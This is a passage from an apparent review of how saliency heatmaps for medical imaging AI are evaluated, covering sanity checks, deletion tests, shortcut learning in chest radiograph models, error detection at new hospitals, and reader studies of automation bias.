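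Passing the randomization test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights in some way. For example, a faulty program that coloured the least important regions red would also pass, because its map would change when the weights were scrambled. The test also uses no diagnoses, so it cannot show whether a map helps anyone spot an error. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, maps that passed the test still did not flag wrong predictions at a new hospital.

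Later researchers applied the tests to other systems, including networks that draw boxes around objects (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, 2023). In radiology, Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; final version in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, October 2021). They used two collections of chest radiographs, one for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and one for pneumonia. They scrambled the network from the output layer down to the first and measured how much each map changed. Five of the eight methods failed on the collapsed-lung images, and two of those five, integrated gradients and XRAI, also failed on the pneumonia images.

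Grad-CAM passed on both collections, as did Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM, both of which the 2024 review names as insensitive to a network's weights. The threshold for passing may explain part of this disagreement. Arun and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. A method passed if its maps before and after scrambling were less alike than its maps of two different patients. The threshold is therefore stricter for methods whose maps vary greatly between patients than for those whose maps all look similar. Anyone claiming that a heatmap "passed the sanity checks" should specify the network, the images and the threshold.

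### Retraining the network

Arun and colleagues also tested whether a doctor would see a similar map if the developer trained the network again. They measured repeatability by training the same architecture twice from different random starting points and comparing the two maps of each radiograph. They measured reproducibility by comparing maps from two different architectures. Their low threshold was a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.5, and their high threshold was the similarity between the outputs of two separately trained networks built to outline the disease or draw a box around it.

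On the collapsed-lung images, most methods fell short of even the lower benchmark for repeatability. XRAI scored highest, at 0.64, and a smoothed gradient method scored lowest, at 0.18. By comparison, two networks trained to outline collapsed lung produced nearly identical outputs, with an SSIM of 0.98. On the pneumonia images, XRAI scored 0.84 and was the only method to exceed the higher benchmark (0.80).

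Their localization test compared the methods with a demanding baseline, the average of all the expert outlines in the training and validation images. This average mask is the same for every patient, so it shows where the disease usually occurs but uses nothing from the patient's own radiograph. On both collections, only XRAI marked the disease significantly better than the average mask. The table gives the results for six of the eight methods, with collapsed lung first and pneumonia second in each cell. The last two columns use the low bar.

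| Method | Better localization than the average mask | Passes weight randomization | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Integrated gradients | No / no | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| Guided Backprop | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / yes |
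| XRAI | Yes / yes | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes |

The results for XRAI show why stability alone is weak evidence that a heatmap reflects the model. A map that ignored the network, such as the output of an edge detector, would score a perfect 1 for repeatability because retraining would not change it. A stable map can reassure a doctor only if it also changes when the network's weights are randomized.

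An unstable map may still be correct. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, one on the lung's edge and the other on a chest drain, and faithful maps of them should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that two networks' explanations need not match, though they consider some robustness desirable. Instability still matters in practice because a software update could move the red patch without changing the accuracy. For users who mainly want to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to outline it, which did better than every heatmap method in their localization tests.

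In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues changed the radiographs instead of the model's weights, so slightly that experts had trouble telling which images were altered. With a commercial prototype, the AUROC fell by 8.6% while the saliency map stayed the same. A radiologist looking at the map would have had no sign that the predictions had become less reliable. Because the drop was measured across a set of deliberately altered images, it doesn't show how often ordinary radiographs would cause the same problem.

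### Removing the marked pixels

Scrambling and retraining show whether a map changes when the network does. To test whether the network responds to the pixels the map marks, a researcher can remove those pixels and run the network again. A deletion test removes small patches of the image, starting with those the map marks most strongly, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and puts the patches back in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. Each test's score is the area under its confidence curve, so a faithful map should score low on deletion and high on insertion.

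Removing a patch is difficult because something has to take its place. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four ways of removing patches, using a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention weights to control how much each patch draws on the others. Three of the methods filled patches with a fixed value: an extreme black, an extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the network's computation.

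The table shows deletion scores for the two strongest methods and for patches removed in random order. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention weights of all layers.

| Replacement for the patch | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
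| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead with black patches, Grad-CAM is ahead with the darkest value and with white, and they tie under attention masking. These differences are tiny and the confidence intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish which method is better. The choice of replacement affects the comparison with random order much more clearly. With black patches, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the 0.355 for random order, and a developer who used only this protocol might conclude that the maps contained no information. With attention masking, the same maps from the same network did far better than random. Poolpol and colleagues think that the black and white squares themselves disturbed the network, because their values lay outside the range of the test scans.

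The ranking also depended on whether the maps were specific to one label. An ordinary Grad-CAM map explains one label, whereas some attention maps are the same for every label. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three labels. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of any method in that comparison. This suggests that some of its advantage came from information about the chosen label.

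The network was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for a more accurate one. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a heatmap should be faithful to a poor network too. All the label-specific methods highlighted the lesion in the malignant scan they showed as an example, although the methods' deletion scores on malignant scans differed substantially. A radiologist could not have told from those heatmaps which one identified the patches that mattered most to the output.

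A good score on a deletion test shows that the marked patches affect the network's output more than other patches do, but not what the network detected in them. For example, a map that marks a chest drain would rightly pass if removing the drain lowered the pneumonia score.

### What a map without information would score

Localization scores should be compared with chance because a large lesion is easier to hit than a small one. Jaheen (2026) examined this problem in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, using 1,345 mammogram views containing cancer. Dense breasts have more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. Jaheen tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one small window of the image at a time and records how far the model's score falls.

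For the pointing game, Jaheen counted a hit if the brightest point was within 5 mm of the lesion. Random points in the breast would score a hit rate equal to the share of the breast area within that distance, so if that zone covers a fifth of the breast, they would score 20%. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a pointing-game accuracy of 91% for its Grad-CAM maps. Random points would probably score far lower because most lung tumours are small, but a fixed map of where tumours usually occur would be a harder baseline to beat.

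Jaheen's second measure, the energy lift, compares how much saliency per pixel falls in the lesion with how much falls elsewhere:

$$\text{energy lift} = \log_2 \frac{\text{saliency per pixel in the lesion}}{\text{saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast}}$$

Suppose that 10% of a map's total saliency falls in the lesion. If the lesion takes up 10% of the breast, the map does no better than uniform colouring, and the lift is 0. If the lesion takes up 2%, each of its pixels gets about 5.4 times as much saliency as a pixel elsewhere, and the lift is about 2.4. Reporting only "10% inside the lesion" would make the two maps look equally good. A small correction keeps the lift finite when the lesion gets no saliency.

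Grad-CAM's brightest point hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts, so women with dense breasts would have received worse maps, whatever the cause. Chance would have slightly favoured dense breasts, so it does not explain the gap. Differences in cancer type explain much of it. In dense breasts, 59% of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in other breasts, and the maps marked calcifications less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for such differences, the remaining energy-lift gaps were small for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Occlusion still had a significant gap, mostly because of one of the three networks, but an exploratory analysis that adjusted each method separately found no significant gaps.

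A map can also mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else. Jaheen therefore tests the classifier itself as well as localization. The program fills in the lesion with values from the surrounding tissue and records how far the malignancy score falls. It then does the same to up to five patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracts their average effect. Suppose the heatmap peaks on the lesion, but filling in the lesion lowers the score by 0.1, and so does filling in an ordinary patch. The pointing game would count a hit even though the classifier relied on the lesion no more than on other tissue.

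Jaheen found that the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts than in other breasts, and an exploratory adjustment for case mix did not remove the difference. This result is an average over many views, so we can't tell from it how many individual maps marked a lesion that the classifier hardly used. The audit used digitized films from a single collection, in which radiologists had already found every lesion. The networks classified these lesions as malignant or benign, so the test included no cancers completely hidden by dense tissue.

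### Asking clinicians which map looks better

Some developers test a map by showing it to the people who would use it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, studied medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They found that the models' attention often didn't match the region relevant to the question, and they developed a procedure that blocks attention to patches outside the most strongly attended areas. Five experienced clinicians then compared attention maps from the original and modified models for 20 cases. The two maps appeared in random order, and the clinicians didn't know which was which. They judged the modified model's map more clinically reasonable and trustworthy 76% of the time.

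Blinding prevented the clinicians from favouring the new procedure by name, but their preference still did not measure faithfulness. They could compare each map with their knowledge of anatomy and disease, but they had no access to the model's computation. The question also did not require them to predict the model's answer or decide whether it was correct. They praised the better focus and reduced noise, which is roughly what one would expect from a procedure that suppresses weak, scattered attention. A map could have both qualities without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

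Liu and colleagues separately found that, with the procedure, the model's average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 65.3% to 68.4%. But doctors may still find the map more convincing when the answer is wrong, and the preference study did not test for that.

*PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest radiograph classifier, reports a similar exercise that used ratings instead of choices. Clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correctly classified images, so the rating cannot show whether maps for wrong predictions would have looked less plausible. Clinicians can also approve of a method that does badly on technical tests. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backprop highly, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps resembled those of an edge detector.

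| Test | Property measured | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Match between the marked region and an expert's outline | The network may be using something else in the same region |
| Weight randomization | Dependence of the map on what the network learned | A map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe the computation |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | Stability of the map across separately trained networks | A map that ignores the network is perfectly stable |
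| Deletion and insertion | Effect of the marked pixels on the output | The score depends on what replaces the pixels, and the meaning of the pixels stays unknown |
| Lesion reliance | Effect of the lesion on the classifier's score | It tests the classifier, so the map may still be unfaithful |
| Clinicians' preference | Plausibility | A convincing map may not reflect the model |

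## Whether a heatmap can reveal a wrong prediction or a shortcut

Much of the good reputation of heatmaps comes from chest radiograph models that turned out to rely on features of the hospital instead of signs of disease. Even people without expert training can see that a red patch over a metal marker in the corner of a film is suspicious. In the two best-known cases, however, researchers discovered that the models were unreliable through tests at other hospitals, and the maps helped them find out why.

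### Hospital markers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to detect pneumonia on radiographs from two hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those systems, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. The final version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), reports the same figures.

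Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of films) than at the NIH (1.2%), so a network could predict pneumonia much better by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking films by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. They then resampled the data to control the difference in pneumonia rates. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the combined test films and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the combined films and dropped to 0.641 on the Indiana films. This experiment, which used no heatmaps, is the most direct evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

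Zech and colleagues made the heatmaps from a different network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of NIH films, and its maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps show that a network can recognize a hospital by its token, but not that the pneumonia network did so. The token was also only one of many clues. Of the 49 regions in each film's map, an average of 35.7 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The token stood out on individual films only after Zech and colleagues subtracted this widespread evidence. A developer who covered the token because of the map would have left most of the shortcut in place.

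Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films without a mistake. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency films with inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, learned more from their saliency maps. They copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors, whose developers had taken positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

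DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps with an extension of integrated gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the diaphragm. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative film. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative film, enough to take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a film, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the output. The researchers also identified the markers and borders as possible shortcuts without saliency maps, by training a pair of networks to redraw negative films as positive ones, and the reverse, and checking what the networks altered.

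DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation is not enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. For example, their networks relied on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed between positive and negative films in both of their datasets. But the maps only suggested which features to test, and the researchers needed the swaps to show that the networks used them. They already knew that the networks had failed elsewhere, which gave them a reason to take a highlighted marker seriously. We can't tell from this case whether anyone would have pursued the marker in a model that had passed external validation.

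Heatmaps could have given the first warning about the three COVID-19 detectors in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021). The detectors had AUROCs above 0.93 on an open collection of films but did clearly worse on external data. A clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps from the open collection found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy areas in both lungs that are typical of the infection. A developer could have done this review before obtaining any films from another hospital. The review worked as a check of the models but not of individual predictions, since one of the maps that highlighted the wrong areas accompanied a correct diagnosis of COVID-19 with a probability of 93.8%.

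### The chest drain

These maps raised suspicion because they highlighted areas outside the lungs. A map would not raise suspicion in this way if the shortcut overlapped the disease, and the clearest example is the chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a reproduction of CheXNet, the pneumonia detector mentioned earlier, which also scores films for collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present, and found that 80% had one.

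| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not reported |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model does much worse than its overall figure of 0.87 on the patients who most need the diagnosis. If a patient has a drain, doctors have already found and treated the collapse, whereas an untreated collapse can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a label covers distinct groups of patients that nobody has recorded and the model does badly on one of them.

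They did not test heatmaps, so we can only infer from anatomy what a map would have shown. A drain runs into the space around the lung where the air has collected. A sharp map that traced the drain would expose the shortcut. On a grid with cells 3.5 cm across, however, a cell that contains the drain can easily contain the edge of the collapsed lung too. The doctor would then see red over the disease even if the network had responded only to the drain.

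The radiologist's review of errors did find the drain, and so did a clustering program that grouped the collapsed-lung films by the network's internal features. In the group with many errors, 17% of the films showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The program failed to separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone radiographs, so it is not a dependable substitute for the radiologist.

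A model can also perform worse on a hidden group without using any shortcut. A hip fracture network in the same study had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones. A saliency map would have no foreign object to highlight, because the fractures themselves are hard to see.

Detecting failures in unrecorded subgroups remains an open problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that developers usually compare accuracy across recorded categories, which cannot expose a failure caused by unrecorded differences in the image signal. Clustering a network's internal features may also miss such failures, because training encourages the network to ignore these differences and the features may no longer contain them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to find subgroups when the records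 needed to define them are missing.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to a user who does not already know what it is. They planted artifacts in training images, so they knew which networks relied on a shortcut. Heatmaps and the two other kinds of explanation they tested were ineffective, especially when the artifact was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Heatmaps could also suggest that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not. These results fit the hospital cases, in which researchers either suspected a site effect beforehand or altered the image to confirm what the heatmap suggested.

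### Right and wrong flags at three sites

A shortcut is a fault in the model as a whole, but a doctor with one patient needs to know whether the output for that patient is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help identify wrong outputs when a model is used at a new hospital. They trained the convolutional network described earlier and a vision transformer on the same NIH radiographs. They then tested both models on NIH films they had set aside, on 720 films from Stanford Hospital, and on 3,000 films from two hospitals in Hanoi.

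Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pairing of a radiograph with a finding such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. A flag is a decision in which the output exceeds the threshold. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors for a heatmap to expose. The thresholds chosen at the NIH also transferred badly. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (edema) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although it still generally ranked patients with edema above those without it.

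To measure plausibility without a human judge, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly each map concentrates on the chest. Software outlines the lungs and heart and joins them into one slightly enlarged region. The anatomical enrichment of a map is then

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total that falls in the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest covers half of the image and 80% of the map falls inside it, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image would score 1, and a map entirely inside the chest would score 2. Dividing by the area makes scores comparable between hospitals, since some frame the chest more tightly than others.

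Before the analysis, the researchers predicted that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and that wrong flags would have less concentrated maps than right ones. They also expected enrichment to improve an error detector based on the model's confidence.

The maps changed at new hospitals, but not consistently. The convolutional network's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps changed in both directions. A hospital that monitored average enrichment might therefore notice a change, but it could not conclude that the network had become less reliable.

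The measure for the other two hypotheses is also an AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence is the distance between the output and the threshold. The detector combines confidence with how much the output changes when the image is mirrored. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and applied it unchanged elsewhere.

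| Network and site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change in the detector's AUROC when enrichment is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

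Enrichment clearly separated correct from incorrect flags only for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where it still did worse than confidence. Adding enrichment to the detector never helped noticeably. Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

Adding enrichment made the convolutional network's detector worse in Hanoi, although enrichment alone was informative there. At the NIH, among flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration on the chest as weak evidence of an error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right, so the detector marked down flags that were more likely to be correct. The relationship also reversed between the hospitals with LIME and SHAP, which suggests that Grad-CAM was not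 the cause. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi, the weight on enrichment changed sign, but the gain of 0.009 was not statistically significant.

The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. In Hanoi, maps for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, compared with 1.33 for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. The convolutional network flagged infiltration on 195 films, but only 58 films had it, so at least 137 of these flags were wrong. Enrichment could predict errors simply because infiltration flags had low values and were often false. This would not help a doctor judge which of two infiltration flags to trust. Within single findings, the typical AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

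In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's 1,160 flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1% (about 244 of 580 flags), while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3% (about 292 of 580). At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of false flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Chapagai and colleagues added these comparisons after the planned analysis and describe them as exploratory.

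A simple explanation for the weak results is that a confident false flag needs strong evidence for the finding somewhere in the image, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct flag. In the convolutional network, the full map only shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed across the image. The location of that evidence could still have added information beyond the model's confidence, since enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence among flagged findings, but enrichment had little to do with whether the flag was right.

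The maps carried some information about findings the networks had missed. When the convolutional network did not flag a finding, the map was more concentrated if the finding was present than if it was absent, a sign of evidence that fell just short of the threshold. After the detector was refitted on local labels, enrichment raised its AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use those cases to adjust the thresholds instead.

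The study has three limits. First, enrichment is only one summary of a map, and a lenient one, because a map on the wrong lung scores as well as a map on the lesion. Other properties, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might work better. Second, no radiologists took part, so the study did not test how readers would use the maps. Third, the NIH labels are noisy. Some of the "false" flags were probably real findings that the labels missed, which may have contributed to the reversal. Panels of radiologists labelled the films from Stanford and Hanoi, so the poor results there do not depend on noisy test labels.

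### Heatmaps on polyps

A study of colonoscopy images appears to contradict these findings. In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) tested four algorithms that classify bowel polyps as benign or premalignant. They used 2,133 images of 376 polyps from two Dutch hospitals. A physician outlined each polyp, and the researchers calculated how much of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on it. All four algorithms were more likely to diagnose a polyp correctly when more of the heatmap was on it.

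Each additional percentage point of the heatmap on the polyp multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by between 1.013 and 1.039. Ten more points correspond to 14% higher odds for the algorithm with the weakest association and 47% higher odds for the one with the strongest. A 75% chance of a correct diagnosis would then become about 77% or 81%. Thijssen and colleagues suggest that an endoscopist who sees the heatmap stray from the polyp could reposition the endoscope and take another image.

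The two studies measured different things. Thijssen and colleagues compared the map with the outline of the lesion, whereas enrichment compares it only with the chest. Every colonoscopy image contained a polyp, so they could compare the map with a lesion even when the diagnosis was wrong. A false positive on a chest radiograph often has no lesion to outline. An endoscopist can also see the polyp and judge at once whether the map covers it, but a radiologist who already knew exactly where the lesion was would need the map much less.

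Poor image quality may explain part of the association. If a polyp is blurred or partly out of view, that may cause both a misplaced heatmap and a wrong diagnosis. Taking another image would then be sensible advice, even if the heatmap did not reflect how the algorithm reached its diagnosis. Thijssen and colleagues did not examine whether blur or bad lighting affects the heatmap's position.

They also did not compare the heatmap with the algorithm's confidence score, so we don't know whether the heatmap adds any information to that score. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's enrichment was also associated with correct flags. If Chapagai and colleagues had studied only that network at that site and ignored confidence, they could have reported a similar success. Zain and colleagues, whose study they cite, examined the heatmaps' overlap with the radiologists' boxes in the same Vietnamese collection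 and warned against treating that overlap as evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

The algorithms in the polyp study were also weak. Only 28 of the 376 polyps were benign, so a program that called every polyp premalignant would have been right for 93% of them, while the best algorithm was right for 79% of images. Thijssen and colleagues acknowledge that the association may not hold for better algorithms. They call for external validation and say that trust should not rest on a well-placed heatmap alone.

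### The plausible map as a diagnostic test

Doctors already have a way to calculate how much a finding should change their minds. They convert the initial probability to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the finding is among true cases divided by how common it is among false ones:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

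Here the "test" is whether the heatmap looks plausible, and a "true case" is a correct flag. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, 43.4% of flags were correct, so the initial odds are 0.434/0.566, or 0.767. Suppose the heatmap looks plausible for 97% of correct flags and 95% of wrong ones (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, which raises the odds to 0.783. A plausible heatmap should therefore raise a doctor's confidence in a flag by only half a percentage point, to about 43.9%.

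Raising the probability to 90% would require a likelihood ratio of about 12. If 97% of correct flags still had a plausible map, at most about 8% of wrong flags could have one.

Likelihood ratios calculated from the false-flag rates in Chapagai and colleagues' study are also far below that. In Hanoi, the ratio was about 1.8 for flags in the more confident half and about 1.3 for flags in the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, the ratio for high enrichment was about 0.95, so a flag was slightly less likely to be right when its map was concentrated on the chest.

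In the invented example, an implausible map is more informative than a plausible one, but it is also rare. Of 1,000 flags, 434 are right and 566 are wrong. The map looks implausible for 13 of the right flags and 28 of the wrong ones, so a flag with an implausible map has only a 32% chance of being right. A doctor who dismissed all 41 of these flags would lose 13 correct findings and still face 538 wrong flags with plausible maps.

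## Reader experiments with correct and incorrect AI advice

If plausible heatmaps accompany wrong flags nearly as often as right ones, seeing one should have little effect on whether a doctor trusts the flag. Researchers have tested how doctors respond by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and measuring how far their accuracy falls. To measure the heatmap's effect, they must also give some doctors the same wrong advice without a heatmap, which several well-known experiments did not do.

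### Wrong advice without a heatmap

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

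| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. These figures compare grading with correct advice to grading with wrong advice, but neither with unaided reading, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the figures do not carry over directly to practice because the system was simulated and its error rate was high.

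A University of Nottingham study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, used real errors by a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. It outlined any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

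For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47. The researchers attribute the undetected lesions to reduced search effort when the tool failed to highlight the right area (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

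False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 cases with a harmless mark, median specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly left alone) rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when unaided, but only two did when the tool showed three prompts with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. These low scores may have reassured the readers. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, reports that readers also spent less time on each fixation in the false-positive cases (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56).

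The unaided round always came first, so practice could explain some of the improvement in specificity. Practice is a poor explanation for the drop in sensitivity, because readers should find more cancers when they see a case again. The study used only one vendor's software, and Hall notes that the readers had little experience working with AI.

Even an excellent heatmap would do little about missed findings, the kind of software error that hurt the Nottingham readers' performance most. Software generally displays a map only for findings it has flagged, so when it misses one, the reader usually has no map to inspect for signs of a mistake, such as a highlight in an odd place. Chapagai and colleagues found that maps for unflagged findings carried some information, but a radiologist would need to look at one for every finding the software had ruled out.

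An incorrect AI mark can also lead readers to mistake a harmless structure for a diseased one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones.

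### Heatmaps from a biased model

A 2023 trial in *JAMA*, led from the University of Michigan, tested whether heatmaps keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. It enrolled 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest radiographs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

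Clinicians' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The researchers then randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the model's output alone and 226 to see it with a heatmap. Each clinician received three cases with output from a standard model and three with output from a deliberately biased one. The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

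| Model | Output alone | Output with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the advice was biased, the clinicians with heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the heatmaps helped, but it does not rule out that they recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased advice.

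University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. In the terms used earlier, these maps were faithful but implausible. They should have been among the easiest warnings to notice, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who has never learned what the colours mean may ignore a highlighted patch over the collarbone.

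A model that relied on something inside the lung would have been harder to catch. The trial therefore supports the claim that clinicians cannot be counted on to spot a fault from a heatmap, but not the stronger claim that heatmaps cause misplaced trust, because clinicians who saw them did slightly better with both models. Most participants were not specialists in reading radiographs, and each saw only three biased outputs, in written cases that did not affect a real patient's care.

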